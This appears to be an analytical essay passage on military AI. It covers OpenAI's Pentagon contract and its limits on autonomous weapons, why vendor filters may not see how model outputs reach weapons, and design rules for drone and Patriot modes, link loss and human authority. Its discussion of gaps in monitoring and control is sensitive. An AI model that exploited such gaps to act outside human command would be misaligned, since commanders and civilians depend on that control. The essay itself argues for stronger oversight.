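OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon offers less protection than the company's public position. OpenAI says it won't allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published bars the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause may rule out very little.

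OpenAI also says the contract ties the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change later. The published text gives the directive's date, but the clause about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date.

In practice, then, the protection comes mostly from OpenAI's filters and staff, which the company says will let it verify that nobody crosses its limits. They can probably catch an explicit request to guide a drone to its target. But a request to rank fifty vehicles by military importance looks much the same whether an officer reads the answer or a program sends it straight to a weapon. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to see what happens to the answer after it leaves the model.

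Cloud deployment still makes oversight easier. The company can keep records, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model, all of which would be hard to do with a copy on a drone. But a supervised system built around the model loses it whenever the link fails. If designers add a different onboard model as a backup, they again have two models with different errors.

### When sharing is reasonable

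The most direct test would give some crews one system that switches modes and other crews a separate system for each role, with the same classifier in every system. Testers would cut the link at unexpected moments and count attacks on wrong targets, orders that crews gave because they had mistaken the mode, and instructions lost in the change between modes. Separate systems would probably cause less confusion but lose more instructions. The balance could well differ between a missile battery and a drone, so a result for one would be weak evidence about the other.

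Whatever such a test shows, officials should approve each mode separately, with its own evidence and operating envelope. Supervised missions can supply part of the evidence for the autonomous mode if the log keeps the classifier's outputs from before anyone corrected them. In the example, that log would contain ten errors instead of three.

Good supervised results can make people less inclined to ask for this. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people question an AI system less the longer it performs well, and that risks can build up quickly without continuous validation. Their essay reports no experiment, but the Army's experience with Patriot after 1991 fits their argument.

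Separate approval also requires someone to notice that a new mode exists. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites criticism that early armed drones did not get proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. A software update could similarly give a supervised drone an autonomous mode without reviewers noticing. The directive requires senior review when a modification turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. But Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. An official declined to discuss individual weapons when asked about this in 2023, so outsiders know little about how strictly the Pentagon applies the rule.

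Everyone whose orders depend on the current mode has to be able to see it, including people at a higher headquarters. Showing what the system will do is safer than showing the name of the mode. Before the director's order took effect, a screen could have displayed "Batteries in automatic: ready launchers will fire at this track" and asked for confirmation. Designers can also avoid having the same command prepare a weapon in one mode and fire it in another. Once a link has failed, the operator can't see the mode, so the screen should show when contact ended and what the drone is allowed to do next, for example "Link lost 14:05. May finish attack on boat 3 until 14:06, then returns."

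Someone must also have explicit authority to change the mode. If a drone becomes autonomous whenever it loses its link, an enemy can trigger the change by jamming the link, and can choose to do so when the drone is near a ferry. Losing the link should therefore give the drone no new permissions. If a commander wants it to keep hunting without the link, they should authorize that before launch, for a particular area and period, based on tests without a supervisor. When contact returns, the drone should report what it has done and wait for an officer to take over, as in any other hand-over.

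Finally, the system needs a safe default for when a permission has expired or its parts register different modes. The naval drone can go home, but a Patriot battery that has lost contact with its headquarters has no equally safe option, because holding fire may kill its crew and firing may kill a friendly pilot. The battery could have a different default for each kind of target, such as firing automatically at ballistic missiles but requiring the crew's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. That might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the battery was firing at a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Automatic firing would therefore also require a second radar to confirm the track whenever there is time.
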